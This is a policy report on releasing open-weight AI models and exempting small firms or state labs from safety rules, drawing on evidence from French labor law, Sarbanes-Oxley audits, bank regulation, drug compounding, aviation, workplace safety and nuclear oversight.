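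Developers can also stage a release simply by finishing tests before they publish the weights. Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights but only previewed Inkling-Small, and said it would release the smaller model's weights after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

A monitored stage before the weights are released is better at revealing accidents than deliberate attacks. A business whose AI agent deletes the wrong files will complain straight away, while an attacker who knows that the weights are coming can wait until the developer can no longer monitor use. Two months without incident on the developer's servers are therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe to publish.

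Casper and colleagues consider some technical compromises between open and closed release. A developer could publish most of a model but keep a few layers on its own servers, so that nobody could run the full model independently. But the user's computer would have to contact the server for every piece of text, which is slow, and nobody knows how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also encrypt the model so that it works only with the developer's help, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times too few.

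### Tracing altered copies

Tracing can help a hosting site find dangerous copies of a model or help an investigator work out where a copy came from, but it can't stop anyone from misusing the model. One method hides a mark in the weights. Another compares two models' weights to judge whether one was derived from the other.

Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as compression and fine-tuning can make current watermarks on a model's output undetectable, even when nobody is trying to remove them. Comparing weights is more robust but requires many comparisons. Comparing every pair of the roughly 300,000 modified versions of Llama and Qwen would take 45 billion. Checking each version against 50 well-known originals would take only 15 million, which seems manageable because a single comparison takes little compute. But neither approach deals well with models made by combining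 several others, and comparing weights directly doesn't work for a model trained on another model's answers.

More ambitiously, developers could prove mathematically how they trained a model, for instance that they left out certain data. A regulator could then check a claim about filtering without seeing the developer's whole dataset. For now, producing such a proof for a large model would take far too much computation.

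### One model, two releases

Suppose a developer decides that the public shouldn't have any model that can solve more than 50 of 100 hacking tasks. It then tests four forms of its new model and the best open-weight rival on those tasks. The numbers are invented.

| Version tested | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| New model behind the developer's filters | 5 |
| New model as published, with refusals intact | 20 |
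| New model without refusals | 40 |
| New model after a skilled team trains it for hacking | 52 |
| Best downloadable rival after the same training | 48 |

With a closed release, customers get the version that solves 5 tasks, and somebody who defeats both the filters and the refusals gets the version that solves 40. The release can go ahead because 40 is still under the limit, the developer can fix the weakness when it finds out, and it can refuse to let customers train the model for hacking.

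With an open release, everybody may eventually get the version that solves 52 tasks, since one skilled team could make it and share it. That is over the 50-task trigger, so the developer shouldn't publish yet. If the developer could test only the version it planned to publish, it would have to set the trigger at about 19 tasks to reach the same decision. This is why Tse and colleagues recommend lower triggers.

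A developer that tested the model after only removing its refusals would have measured 40 and published it. A developer that looked only at marginal risk might also publish, because the model solves just four more tasks than the rival. With a result this close, it would be sensible to host the model for defenders and reconsider publishing after three months. By then a rival might have reached 52, so publishing would add little risk, or defenders might have patched enough software to justify a higher limit.

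### Hacking skills and the size of the risk

The developer could also try to publish a version without the hacking skills, but nobody has shown publicly that filtering the training data can remove them. Filtering is easier in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of particular experimental findings that a developer can leave out. Hacking mostly requires reading code closely and noticing mistakes, which any good programmer must also do. The attacker can also give the model the target's code. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well in a similar test, because the answer was in the text they were given.

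The evidence from actual models is mixed. gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it was bad at long tasks in general, which suggests that a more capable model would be better at hacking even without special training. But Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise security tasks, and its scores rose sharply. A developer could at least leave out that practice. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but outsiders would need an otherwise identical model trained with that material to measure the effect. A public experiment of this kind, even on a modest-sized model, would be very useful to regulators.

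It is also unclear how much harm open release adds overall. UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-run company. But attackers may care about a model's price as well as its skill. At advertised prices, a long attempt on one of these networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but about 70 attempts with it would cost the same as one with Opus.

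The most useful figure would be the number of attacks that succeeded only because a model was open, but developers can't collect it. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way of knowing what most of them did with it. Police and security companies sometimes recover an attacker's tools, and they could record which model they find and whether somebody had modified it. Regulators would learn more about actual harm from even a few hundred such records than from another round of test scores.

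## What lighter rules for small firms did in other industries

Nobody yet has good records of the harm AI models do, but regulators in older industries have given small firms lighter rules for decades, and economists and accident investigators have studied the results. Lighter rules can take several forms. An exemption removes a duty. Simpler compliance keeps the duty but lets a firm meet it with less paperwork or more time. Financial help keeps the duty but shifts part of the cost to somebody else.

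Whether lighter rules for small firms are safe depends largely on how much harm those firms can do. An oven fire in a bakery with ten staff rarely hurts anyone outside the building, but a pharmacy of the same size can poison people in twenty states if it ships its drugs that far.

### Why French firms stop at 49 employees

When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council of elected staff representatives, form a health and safety committee, and send the Labor Ministry detailed information about everyone it employs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the effects using tax records from 1995 to 2007, which cover about 2.2 million firms a year. Their main estimates use the roughly 200,000 manufacturers.

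The records show a cluster of firms with 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Economists call this bunching, which happens when firms that would otherwise have grown stay just below a legal threshold to avoid the rules that apply above it. About 12% of firms had exactly 49 employees two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

Even low-cost duties can cause bunching. In the model that Garicano and colleagues fitted to the data, a firm with *n* employees pays about *0.023n − 0.94* times a worker's yearly wage once *n* reaches 50. At 50 employees, that is about a fifth of one wage. A firm normally keeps hiring until the last worker brings in barely more than that worker costs, so by stopping at 49 it loses almost nothing and saves the fifth of a wage. In the model, a firm grows past 49 only if it is productive enough to go straight to about 59 employees.

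Garicano and colleagues put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, mainly because French wages can't easily fall to offset the extra cost, so people lose their jobs instead. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3%, and small firms' profits would be about 7% higher because they would pay lower wages without owing the duties. These figures depend heavily on the model. The effect of the duties is estimated to equal a 2.3% tax on labor, but this becomes 0.7% or 5.9% under other plausible assumptions about how fast a manager's effectiveness declines as a firm grows.

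The threshold may also discourage invention. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched patents to 182,347 French firms and found that the share of firms with a patent rises with size but dips just below 50 employees. To test whether the threshold was the cause, they looked at exporters whose foreign markets suddenly grew. A 10% larger market normally led to about 1.1% more patents, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less. They estimated a 5.7% loss of innovation across the economy, enough to cut yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Only minor patents declined. A firm that expects an invention to carry it far past the threshold has less reason to hold back, so thresholds may be less likely to suppress breakthroughs.

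The best evidence against this comes from Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. Employers report their own headcount on tax forms and face no penalty for getting it wrong. When the researchers recalculated each firm's size from social security records, which list every employee, the peak in the number of firms with 49 employees disappeared. Many firms had apparently grown past 50 and kept reporting 49. They also grew about as fast as firms that reported being larger.

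Under-reporting also helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms with one jumped from about 25% to 60% when a firm's declared size reached 50, but didn't jump when its real size did. More than half of the firms with around 70 employees had filed no record of a works council election. Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data and reported similar estimates, because their method relies less on the peak than on a shortage of firms at every size above 50. Askenazy and colleagues don't find that shortage in the social security records either. If they are right, the threshold keeps fewer firms small than people thought and protects fewer workers.

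None of these studies measures what employees gain from a works council, so they can't show that the duties are a mistake. They do show that someone other than the firm must be able to check whatever a threshold measures, which is a problem for AI laws that rely on a developer's own count of its training computation. Exempting small firms from works council duties is at least fairly safe, because a firm with 49 employees can leave at most 49 people without a council.

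### Auditors and small listed companies

After accounting frauds at Enron and other large American companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to report every year on the effectiveness of its internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. An outside auditor must then give an opinion on those controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, repeatedly postponed the section for companies whose outside shareholders held less than $75 million of stock. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's opinion, though their managers must still assess the controls.

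The duty was much more expensive for small companies in proportion to their revenue. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces official figures for the year in which larger companies first had to comply:

| Market value of company | Median audit fees, % of 2003 revenue | Same in 2004, no report on controls filed | Same in 2004, report filed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up to $75 million | 0.64 | 0.79 | 1.14 |
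| $75–250 million | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| $250–500 million | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| over $1 billion | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Among companies that filed the report on internal controls required by Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the smallest paid almost nine times as large a share of their revenue in audit fees as the largest did. Audit fees also rose at small companies that didn't file the report, so Section 404 explains only part of the increase.

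*The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev 2010) used the $75 million threshold as a natural experiment to separate the section's effects from everything else that happened to companies in those years. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended. Compliance was also costly, and on balance it lowered the market value of small companies, which suggests that investors, whom the law was meant to protect, thought it cost those companies more than it was worth.

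Some companies just below the threshold tried to stay there. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that these companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and left fewer shares in outsiders' hands than comparable companies. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, which would help keep their share prices down. Because the threshold is based on the value of shares, a company that needs money can also avoid crossing it by borrowing instead of issuing stock, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016). It then takes on more debt than it otherwise would, which makes it more fragile.

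Exempting small companies from a rule can cost more than it saves. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) compares the savings and costs for companies that didn't need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. Between 2007 and 2014, these companies saved $388 million in audit fees. But some wrongly reported that their controls worked, at a cost of $719 million, or $1.85 for every dollar saved.

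The conflict with Iliev's result is smaller than it seems. Iliev studied the early years, when auditors were still working out what the law required. In 2007 regulators replaced the original auditing standard with a shorter one that let auditors do less work at simpler companies, and a 2009 SEC survey found that the average cost of compliance had fallen by about 19%. Ge and colleagues mostly studied the years after that change, when an auditor's opinion was cheaper than in Iliev's period. Companies that went without the opinion still had to check their own controls, but nobody verified those checks. The 2007 change is the clearest example in these industries of simpler rules making a duty cheaper to meet without removing it.

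Investors in a company with a $75 million float can't lose much more than $75 million on their shares, so here too a small firm can do only limited harm. Unlike most thresholds, this one measures the possible harm more or less directly.

Recent changes have weakened that connection. In 2020 the SEC stopped requiring the opinion from most companies with less than $100 million in yearly revenue (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*). In May 2026 it proposed raising its main size threshold from $700 million in public float to $2 billion. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* reports that another 26.7% of companies would no longer need the opinion. In defence of the plan, Cooley's *SEC proposes simplified filer status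 rules and expanded disclosure accommodations* (2026) cites the SEC's estimate that the affected companies make up only 6.5% of the market's total float.

The proposal would also spare companies that had been reporting to the SEC for less than five years, whatever their size. In a letter to the commission, the law professor Georgiev (2026) lists some that would qualify, including GE Vernova, which has about 75,000 employees and a float of $144 billion but separated from General Electric recently enough to count as new. It already pays for the auditor's opinion and would be allowed to stop. Georgiev supports simplifying the categories, but he calls the evidence that lower compliance costs persuade companies to go public "mixed at best". GE Vernova shows that a company's age can be a poor proxy for its size, which matters when a well-funded AI laboratory asks for a startup's exemption.

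The SEC also changed its definition of a "small entity" in 2026. *SEC finalizes $1B small-entity threshold for RIAs* (Almazora, 2026) reports that an investment adviser now qualifies if it manages up to $1 billion, up from $25 million. About two-thirds of registered advisers meet the new definition, compared with about 3% before. The status only requires the SEC to consider how new rules would affect these firms, and doesn't exempt them from any rule.

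### A bank that outgrew its rules

Until 2018, American banks with more than $50 billion in assets faced stricter federal rules than smaller banks. These included stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. Congress then raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve, the central bank, set the rules for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve chose fairly light rules for most of them.

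Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and they had asked for about $100 billion more by the time regulators closed the bank the next morning. The government guaranteed every deposit there and at another failed bank to stop the panic from spreading. The first estimate of the cost to the deposit insurance fund was $20 billion.

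In a review published that April under Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, the Federal Reserve calculated that the older rules would have required the bank to hold more cash and assets it could sell quickly. The bank would have missed that requirement by about 9% in December 2022 and 17% in February 2023, so supervisors would have had a clear breach to act on. Under the rules in force, the bank didn't have to meet the requirement, and its first stress test wasn't due until 2024, three years after it had passed $100 billion.

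Barr's review criticizes the bank's managers first and doesn't put most of the blame on the lighter rules. Supervisors had 31 unresolved complaints about the bank when it failed and hadn't pressed hard enough on them. The stress tests of the time also assumed falling interest rates, so an earlier test would probably have missed the danger. Barr had helped design the stricter rules as a Treasury official under President Obama, so he was not a neutral judge of their repeal.

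His most useful finding for other industries is that supervisors told the reviewers they had felt pressure after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before objecting to anything. Relief meant for particular duties had made supervisors more timid about enforcement in general.

Silicon Valley Bank, with about $200 billion in assets, was small only in comparison with banks like JPMorgan Chase, which is more than ten times larger. Regulators wrongly assumed that a bank of that size could fail without endangering others. Its fast growth was also a problem, because a threshold with a grace period works only if firms grow slowly. France now waits until a company has had more than 50 employees for five years before imposing some duties, such as sharing profits with staff, and that delay endangers nobody. The same delay would be too long for a bank that tripled in size in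 two years, or for an AI developer whose models can become dangerous in a few months.

### A pharmacy that supplied 23 states

Compounding pharmacies mix drugs to order, such as a liquid version of a pill for a child who can't swallow one. A 1997 federal law exempted them from the factory standards that drug manufacturers must meet, as long as they made each drug for an identified patient with a prescription. State pharmacy boards supervised them. The law set no limit on a pharmacy's size, because someone who fills prescriptions individually can usually hurt only one patient at a time.

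The New England Compounding Center, a private company near Boston, instead made an injectable steroid in bulk and sold it to clinics in 23 states. In 2012 three batches contained mould. About 14,000 people received injections, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 753 infections and 64 deaths, many of them from fungal meningitis. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had inspected the company in 2002 and 2004 and sent it a warning letter in 2006. But court cases had left the agency unsure of its powers over pharmacies, and it had largely deferred to Massachusetts, which did little.

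Congress responded in 2013 with the Drug Quality and Security Act, which kept the exemption for pharmacies that fill individual prescriptions. The act also created a category of "outsourcing facilities", which may make drugs in bulk without prescriptions if they register, meet factory standards, accept federal inspections and report patients' bad reactions. These facilities must meet the same safety standard whatever their size, but those with yearly sales of $1 million or less pay about a third of the usual registration fee.

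It is hard to tell how well this has worked. There has been no outbreak of that size since, but such outbreaks were rare before 2012 too. Fewer than a hundred facilities have registered, while thousands of pharmacies compound drugs, and the FDA can't easily tell which of those pharmacies ship more than they should.

Compounders can also reach a mass market legally. While the weight-loss drug semaglutide was in short supply, federal rules let them make their own versions, which they sold to a great many people. Each pharmacy was a modest business, but together they operated on the scale of a large drug manufacturer without a manufacturer's duties. The FDA declared the shortage over in February 2025 and told them to stop that spring.

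### Small planes and "one level of safety"

Until the late 1990s, American commuter airlines, which flew scheduled services in planes with 30 or fewer seats, followed lighter rules than the big airlines on matters such as training and flight planning. In 1996 they had about 0.40 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, against about 0.25 for large airlines' scheduled flights, according to National Transportation Safety Board figures. The Federal Aviation Administration had already adopted a rule in 1995, promoted as "one level of safety", to end most of the difference. It gave commuter airlines with planes of 10 to 30 seats until March 1997 to meet the large airlines' rules, with later deadlines for some equipment requirements. Planes with nine or fewer seats kept the lighter rules.

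The FAA held small airlines to the same rules as large ones because passengers on small airlines each faced a higher risk, often without knowing it. Many people bought one ticket from a large airline and found themselves on a small partner's plane for the last leg. A crash of a 19-seat plane kills far fewer people than a crash of a jumbo jet, so this reason for equal rules does not depend on the danger of a catastrophe. It applies even where small firms can do only small harm.

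The official statistics make it hard to tell what the rule achieved. The accident rate in the commuter category rose from 0.40 in 1996 to about 2.3 in 1998, but by then most commuter airlines had moved into the large airlines' category. Flying hours in the commuter category had fallen from about 2.8 million a year to 350,000, and the planes left in it were mostly very small, many of them in Alaska. There is also no clean comparison group, because large airlines were getting safer for other reasons. The 1995 rule was probably a good idea, but the evidence for its effect is much weaker than its reputation suggests.

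Equal rules also didn't produce equal safety. The regional airline Colgan Air operated flights for Continental and was subject to the same rules. In February 2009 one of those flights crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people. Investigators blamed the captain's response to a stall warning and criticized Colgan's procedures, and the hearings drew attention to tired, poorly paid pilots. Congress then raised the experience required of airline co-pilots, generally to 1,500 flight hours.

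Bunching also happens in aviation, where charter flights in planes with up to 30 seats still come under the lighter rules. Companies can sell individual tickets on these flights under separate charter regulations. The airline JSX does this with Embraer jets built for 37 to 50 passengers, which it has reduced to 30 seats. This doesn't mean its flights are unsafe, but they look like scheduled flights to passengers, and in June 2024 the FAA announced it intended to rewrite its definitions to cover such services.

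### Deaths at small workplaces

American workplace safety law covers almost every private employer, but enforcement is lighter for the smallest. Employers with ten or fewer staff don't have to keep routine injury records, although they must report deaths and serious injuries. Congress also bars the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from spending money on routine inspections of these employers in industries with low injury rates. OSHA also reduces fines for small firms. In July 2025 it extended the largest of these reductions, 70%, from employers with up to ten staff to those with up to 25.

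Small workplaces are more dangerous for each worker. Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues examined this for RAND in *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (2006). Earlier research had established that death rates were higher at small workplaces, but it hadn't properly separated the size of a workplace from the size of the company that owned it. The difference matters for policy because an exemption based on company size wouldn't cover a fifteen-person depot owned by a national company with a safety department.

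Their study doesn't show that light enforcement causes the extra deaths, because small building firms may also take on more dangerous jobs or have nobody on site whose main task is to supervise. Better evidence on enforcement comes from California, where the state randomly chose some workplaces in hazardous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that inspectors didn't visit. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. These results suggest that routine inspections prevent injuries at a cost employers can bear, though they don't settle whether inspecting the smallest workplaces would be worth an inspector's time.

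OSHA also funds free visits to small businesses by advisers who point out hazards but don't issue fines. The employer must correct any serious hazard they find. The safety standard stays the same, but the small firm doesn't have to pay for a consultant. Free testing would help a small AI developer in a similar way.

Most workplace accidents can hurt only the people on the site, so a small employer's accidents usually harm few people. But a company's headcount doesn't indicate how much explosive material it stores. In April 2013, a fire at a small fertilizer distributor in the town of West, Texas, set off roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders, injured more than 260 and damaged over 150 buildings. OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985.

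### Where size limits the harm

| Rule | Line drawn by | Could a small firm do only small harm? | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French works councils and related duties | 50 employees | yes | bunching at 49, though much of it may be false reporting |
| Auditor's opinion on internal controls | $75 million in public float | yes, investors' losses are limited | high relative cost, but misreporting cost more than the exemption saved |
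| Stricter bank rules | $250 billion in assets, with discretion from $100 billion | no | the exemption removed a warning, among other causes of the failure |
| Factory standards for drugs | individual prescriptions, later bulk production | no, if it ships in bulk | 64 deaths from one exempt company |
| Airline rules | seats per plane | yes per crash, but passengers faced more risk | higher accident rate before the change; effect of the change unclear |
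| Workplace inspections and records | 10 employees | usually | higher death rates at small workplaces; random inspections cut injuries |

Exemptions did the least damage where the measure used to define a firm as small also limited the harm it could do. For example, the law on works councils exempts firms by number of employees, so few workers at each exempt firm go without a council. The worst failures happened where a firm counted as small but could still do great harm, as with the pharmacy, the fertilizer distributor and the bank. A startup with a dangerous AI model is like the pharmacy, because its small size doesn't limit the harm it can do.

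Reducing the cost of a duty has a better record than removing the duty, although researchers have studied it less. The 2007 auditing standard is the best documented example. The reduced fee for drug facilities and OSHA's free visits follow the same principle, but no study of either is as good as those on the exemptions. None of these measures seems to have led to a disaster. If the help tapers off, no firm has to stay small to keep its share of the benefit.

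The most obvious objection to this pattern is that heavy rules fail too. Credit Suisse, one of the banks that international regulators supervised most closely, collapsed in the same month as Silicon Valley Bank, and Colgan's pilots flew under the large airlines' rules. Strict duties can also push people towards something more dangerous. If safety rules make small planes too expensive and an airline leaves a small town, some of its passengers will drive, and driving kills far more people per mile than flying. Hospitals that can't buy a drug from a compounding pharmacy during a shortage may have to treat patients without it.

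Investigators also study disasters and overlook the thousands of exempt firms that never hurt anyone. Suppose the 1997 exemption covered 5,000 pharmacies and the outbreak was the only serious harm it allowed in 15 years. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American agencies use, the 64 deaths amount to a loss of $640 million, or about $8,500 per pharmacy per year. Meeting factory standards would cost a neighbourhood pharmacy far more than that, so on these assumptions, abolishing the exemption for everyone would have cost more than it saved.

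But suppose only 100 of the 5,000 pharmacies were shipping drugs in bulk. Divided among those 100, the value placed on the lives lost is about $427,000 a year per pharmacy, which would pay for a good deal of testing and inspection. The exemption was reasonable for most pharmacies but indefensible for the few bulk shippers, which regulators could have identified by how many vials they shipped. The equivalent for AI is to test what a small developer's model can do before exempting the developer.

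## Whether state labs can be held to safety rules

A public body can escape a rule without the legislative exemption that a small firm usually needs, if nobody is willing or able to enforce the rule against it. This could easily happen with AI, since the laws now in force have no tier for state labs and mostly exclude military and national security work. Governments have run dangerous plants and laboratories for decades, and their record gives some idea of which rules state AI labs could be held to.

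### Ownership, funding and direction

A state owns a lab if it holds the buildings and computers and can replace the people in charge, funds it if it pays most of the bills, and directs it if officials choose the work or set the deadline. Direction probably matters most for safety, because an official who has promised a model by a certain date has much the same reason to hurry as a founder who needs another round of funding. A university that only receives a grant may be under no such pressure.

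A government can own and fund a lab without running it. The US Department of Energy owns and funds Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, and sets its main tasks, but it contracts with a company formed by two university systems and a research nonprofit to run the lab.

| Lab | Tie to the state | What it has made public about AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US national laboratories | owned, funded and directed by the Department of Energy; contractors run most of them | tests of companies' models, but no frontier safety framework in METR's survey |
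| Shanghai AI Lab | state-backed | a risk framework and test results |
| Technology Innovation Institute | part of an Abu Dhabi government research council | a signature on the Seoul commitments, but no framework in METR's survey |
| Makers of Apertus | public universities and a public computing centre; academics direct the work | training data, code and documentation |

The US national laboratories have so far done more to test other developers' models than to build their own. In 2025 the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons worked with Anthropic on a classifier that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. That November President Trump ordered the department to build an AI platform for science from the laboratories' computers and data. The laboratories may therefore become important developers too.

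Shanghai AI Lab has published the most about dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework the lab wrote with Concordia AI to models from several developers. None of them crossed a red line, but the lab couldn't rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Concordia ran the biological and chemical tests. That is more outside involvement than many companies allow, although Concordia had also helped write the framework.

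The Technology Innovation Institute promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still didn't list one that December. It did list one from G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman is the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. G42 relies on American chips and took $1.5 billion from Microsoft in 2024 under a deal that included safety assurances to both governments. Perhaps depending on foreigners made G42 more forthcoming, but comparing two developers isn't enough to show that. The institute's missing framework may not have mattered much yet, because Falcon 180B, its big 2023 model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train, well below even the European threshold.

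The makers of Apertus are more open about their training data than almost any company. They left out data from websites that had opted out of AI training, and they offer users a regularly updated filter that removes personal data from the model's answers. These measures deal mainly with privacy and copyright, which seems a reasonable focus for a model well behind the frontier.

All four are visible because they publish something. A lab whose existence is secret could be doing much better or much worse.

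### The case for trusting the state

A government is already accountable for public safety in a way that a company isn't. Its lab has no shareholders waiting for a product and can abandon a dangerous project without going bankrupt. Secrecy can also make people safer, since a public report on how a model helped design a pathogen might help someone else design one.

States are probably better at protecting weights as well. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the research organization RAND defines five levels of security for AI developers. At the time, no company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may need help from intelligence agencies to reach the top two. Belfield thinks the United States and its allies could train the largest models together, in partnership with companies,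 and expects this to be safer and more secure than leaving it to technology firms. However, he also prefers this partnership to a project run by a single state, so his argument only partly supports national labs.

The best evidence for this side is the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. It is secretive and largely supervises itself, yet it has operated reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accident that released harmful amounts of radiation. The navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s but doesn't attribute either loss to a reactor accident. The programme's director serves for eight years, much longer than most officials, and answers to both the navy and the Energy Department. The civilian nuclear regulator reviews new reactor designs but can't veto them.

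A state can run a dangerous technology safely with little outside supervision, as with naval reactors. But naval crews live beside their reactors, which gives them a strong reason to report faults, and the basic reactor technology has been stable for decades. An AI lab's staff don't bear most of the risk from their model, and AI technology changes every few months.

### The case against self-supervision

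In 1977 the American political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal asked whether a government can regulate itself, and they were pessimistic. An agency that breaks a rule often has allies in the legislature who can change the rule, so political appeals are easier for it than for a company and more likely to succeed.

In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, from completing the Tellico Dam because the dam threatened an endangered fish. The next year Congress exempted the dam. Wilson and Rachal concluded that people who want more regulation may have to accept private ownership, because "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

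Secrecy makes it even harder to hold state labs to safety rules. Outsiders can sometimes embarrass an agency into obeying a rule, but only after they find out that the agency broke it.

### Power plants, hospitals and waterworks

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested the pessimistic view using American environmental law. They chose 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act, because public and private organizations in each group do the same job under the same rules. Their records covered 2000 to 2011 for air and 2010 to 2013 for water. They adjusted for factors including facility size, earlier violations, local incomes, state and year.

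| Outcome | Average for all facilities | Public facilities compared with private ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking any clean air rule in a year | 11% | 9% more likely |
| High-priority clean air violation in a year | 5% | 20% more likely |
| Health violations at water utilities | 0.15 a year | 14% more |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 0.69 a year | 29% more |
| Fine for a clean air violation | – | 20% less likely |
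| Any punishment for a clean air violation | – | 1% less likely, possibly by chance |
| Formal action for a water violation | – | 3% less likely, possibly by chance |

Public facilities did worse on every measure of compliance, but not by much. For clean air, the gap was about one percentage point, and it was not statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility. An earlier study of water utilities concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro read its results as broadly agreeing with theirs. The evidence of leniency toward public facilities is solid only for fines.

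Counting violators without accounting for who owns the facilities can exaggerate how poorly public bodies comply. Davies and Probst found in *Regulating Government* that public bodies made up two-thirds of the major facilities in serious breach of the Clean Water Act. But cities own a large share of the facilities the law covers, mainly sewage works, so public bodies would make up many of the violators even if they were no more likely than companies to break the law.

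The largest gap was in monitoring violations, which are failures to take samples on time, analyse them properly or report the results. Konisky and Teodoro consider these a better sign of how managers behave than health violations, because a utility can't control how clean its source water is. Monitoring violations are also the study's closest equivalent to an AI developer failing in its duties to test and disclose. A careless state lab might therefore neglect its tests before it did anything visibly dangerous.

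Applying these numbers to state labs takes some caution. Most of the public facilities belonged to towns and other local bodies, and only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal. A town's waterworks answers to state and federal officials who don't work for the town, whereas a national AI lab would usually answer to its own government. The gap could well be wider for national labs, but Konisky and Teodoro studied too few federal facilities to say much about it.

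### The Energy Department's nuclear sites

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up because the two jobs conflicted. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation of commercial reactors, but the government's own weapons plants and research reactors went to what became the Energy Department, which has supervised them itself ever since.

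Davies and Probst call the Energy Department's nuclear sites the country's worst hazardous waste problem. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. The contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The department had known about much of the problem but paid no fine.

Congress had already created an outside watchdog in 1988, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Its staff have security clearances, and some work permanently at the sites. The board can investigate and make recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer publicly, but it can't issue fines or close facilities.

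In 1995 an advisory committee recommended going further and putting nearly all nuclear safety at the department's sites under outside regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested this at three facilities in the late 1990s, including a laboratory in Berkeley and a fuel storage basin in South Carolina, and concluded that it could regulate them with few changes. The department decided that the benefits didn't justify the cost and dropped the idea. The trials only simulated regulation, since the commission had no enforcement power, so they showed that outside regulation was feasible but not whether it would make the sites safer.

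### New reactors, shorter rules

In May 2025 President Trump told the Department of Energy to approve at least three experimental reactors and aim for them to reach criticality, the point at which a nuclear reaction sustains itself, by July 4, 2026. The department chose 11 projects from 10 companies. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* that the department then rewrote its safety orders and gave them to the companies without publishing them. The new orders were more than 750 pages shorter, about a third of their original length. A single 23-page directive replaced seven security directives totalling over 500 pages.

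The department removed a requirement to keep radiation doses as far below the legal limit as reasonably achievable. It also stopped requiring an engineer to take personal responsibility for each critical safety system. Staff who helped the companies with their applications reported directly to the energy secretary, whose department was judging those applications under a deadline set by the president.

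Shorter rules aren't necessarily worse. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office under President Biden, told Brumfiel that operators had often applied the rule on radiation doses too strictly and that it was worth reconsidering. But she objected to the secrecy and thought the changes clearly loosened the environmental rules. Lyman (2026), writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, argues in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* that the new standards are vague and hard to enforce. The department said safety was its top priority and published the orders about a month after Brumfiel's story appeared.

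It was free to keep them private because the law treats them as internal directives. In the same month, it wanted to relax some worker safety rules, including those on welding and breathing equipment. Those were formal regulations, so it had to publish the proposal first. The same officials were pursuing the same deadline in both cases, and the main difference was whether the law required them to disclose the changes.

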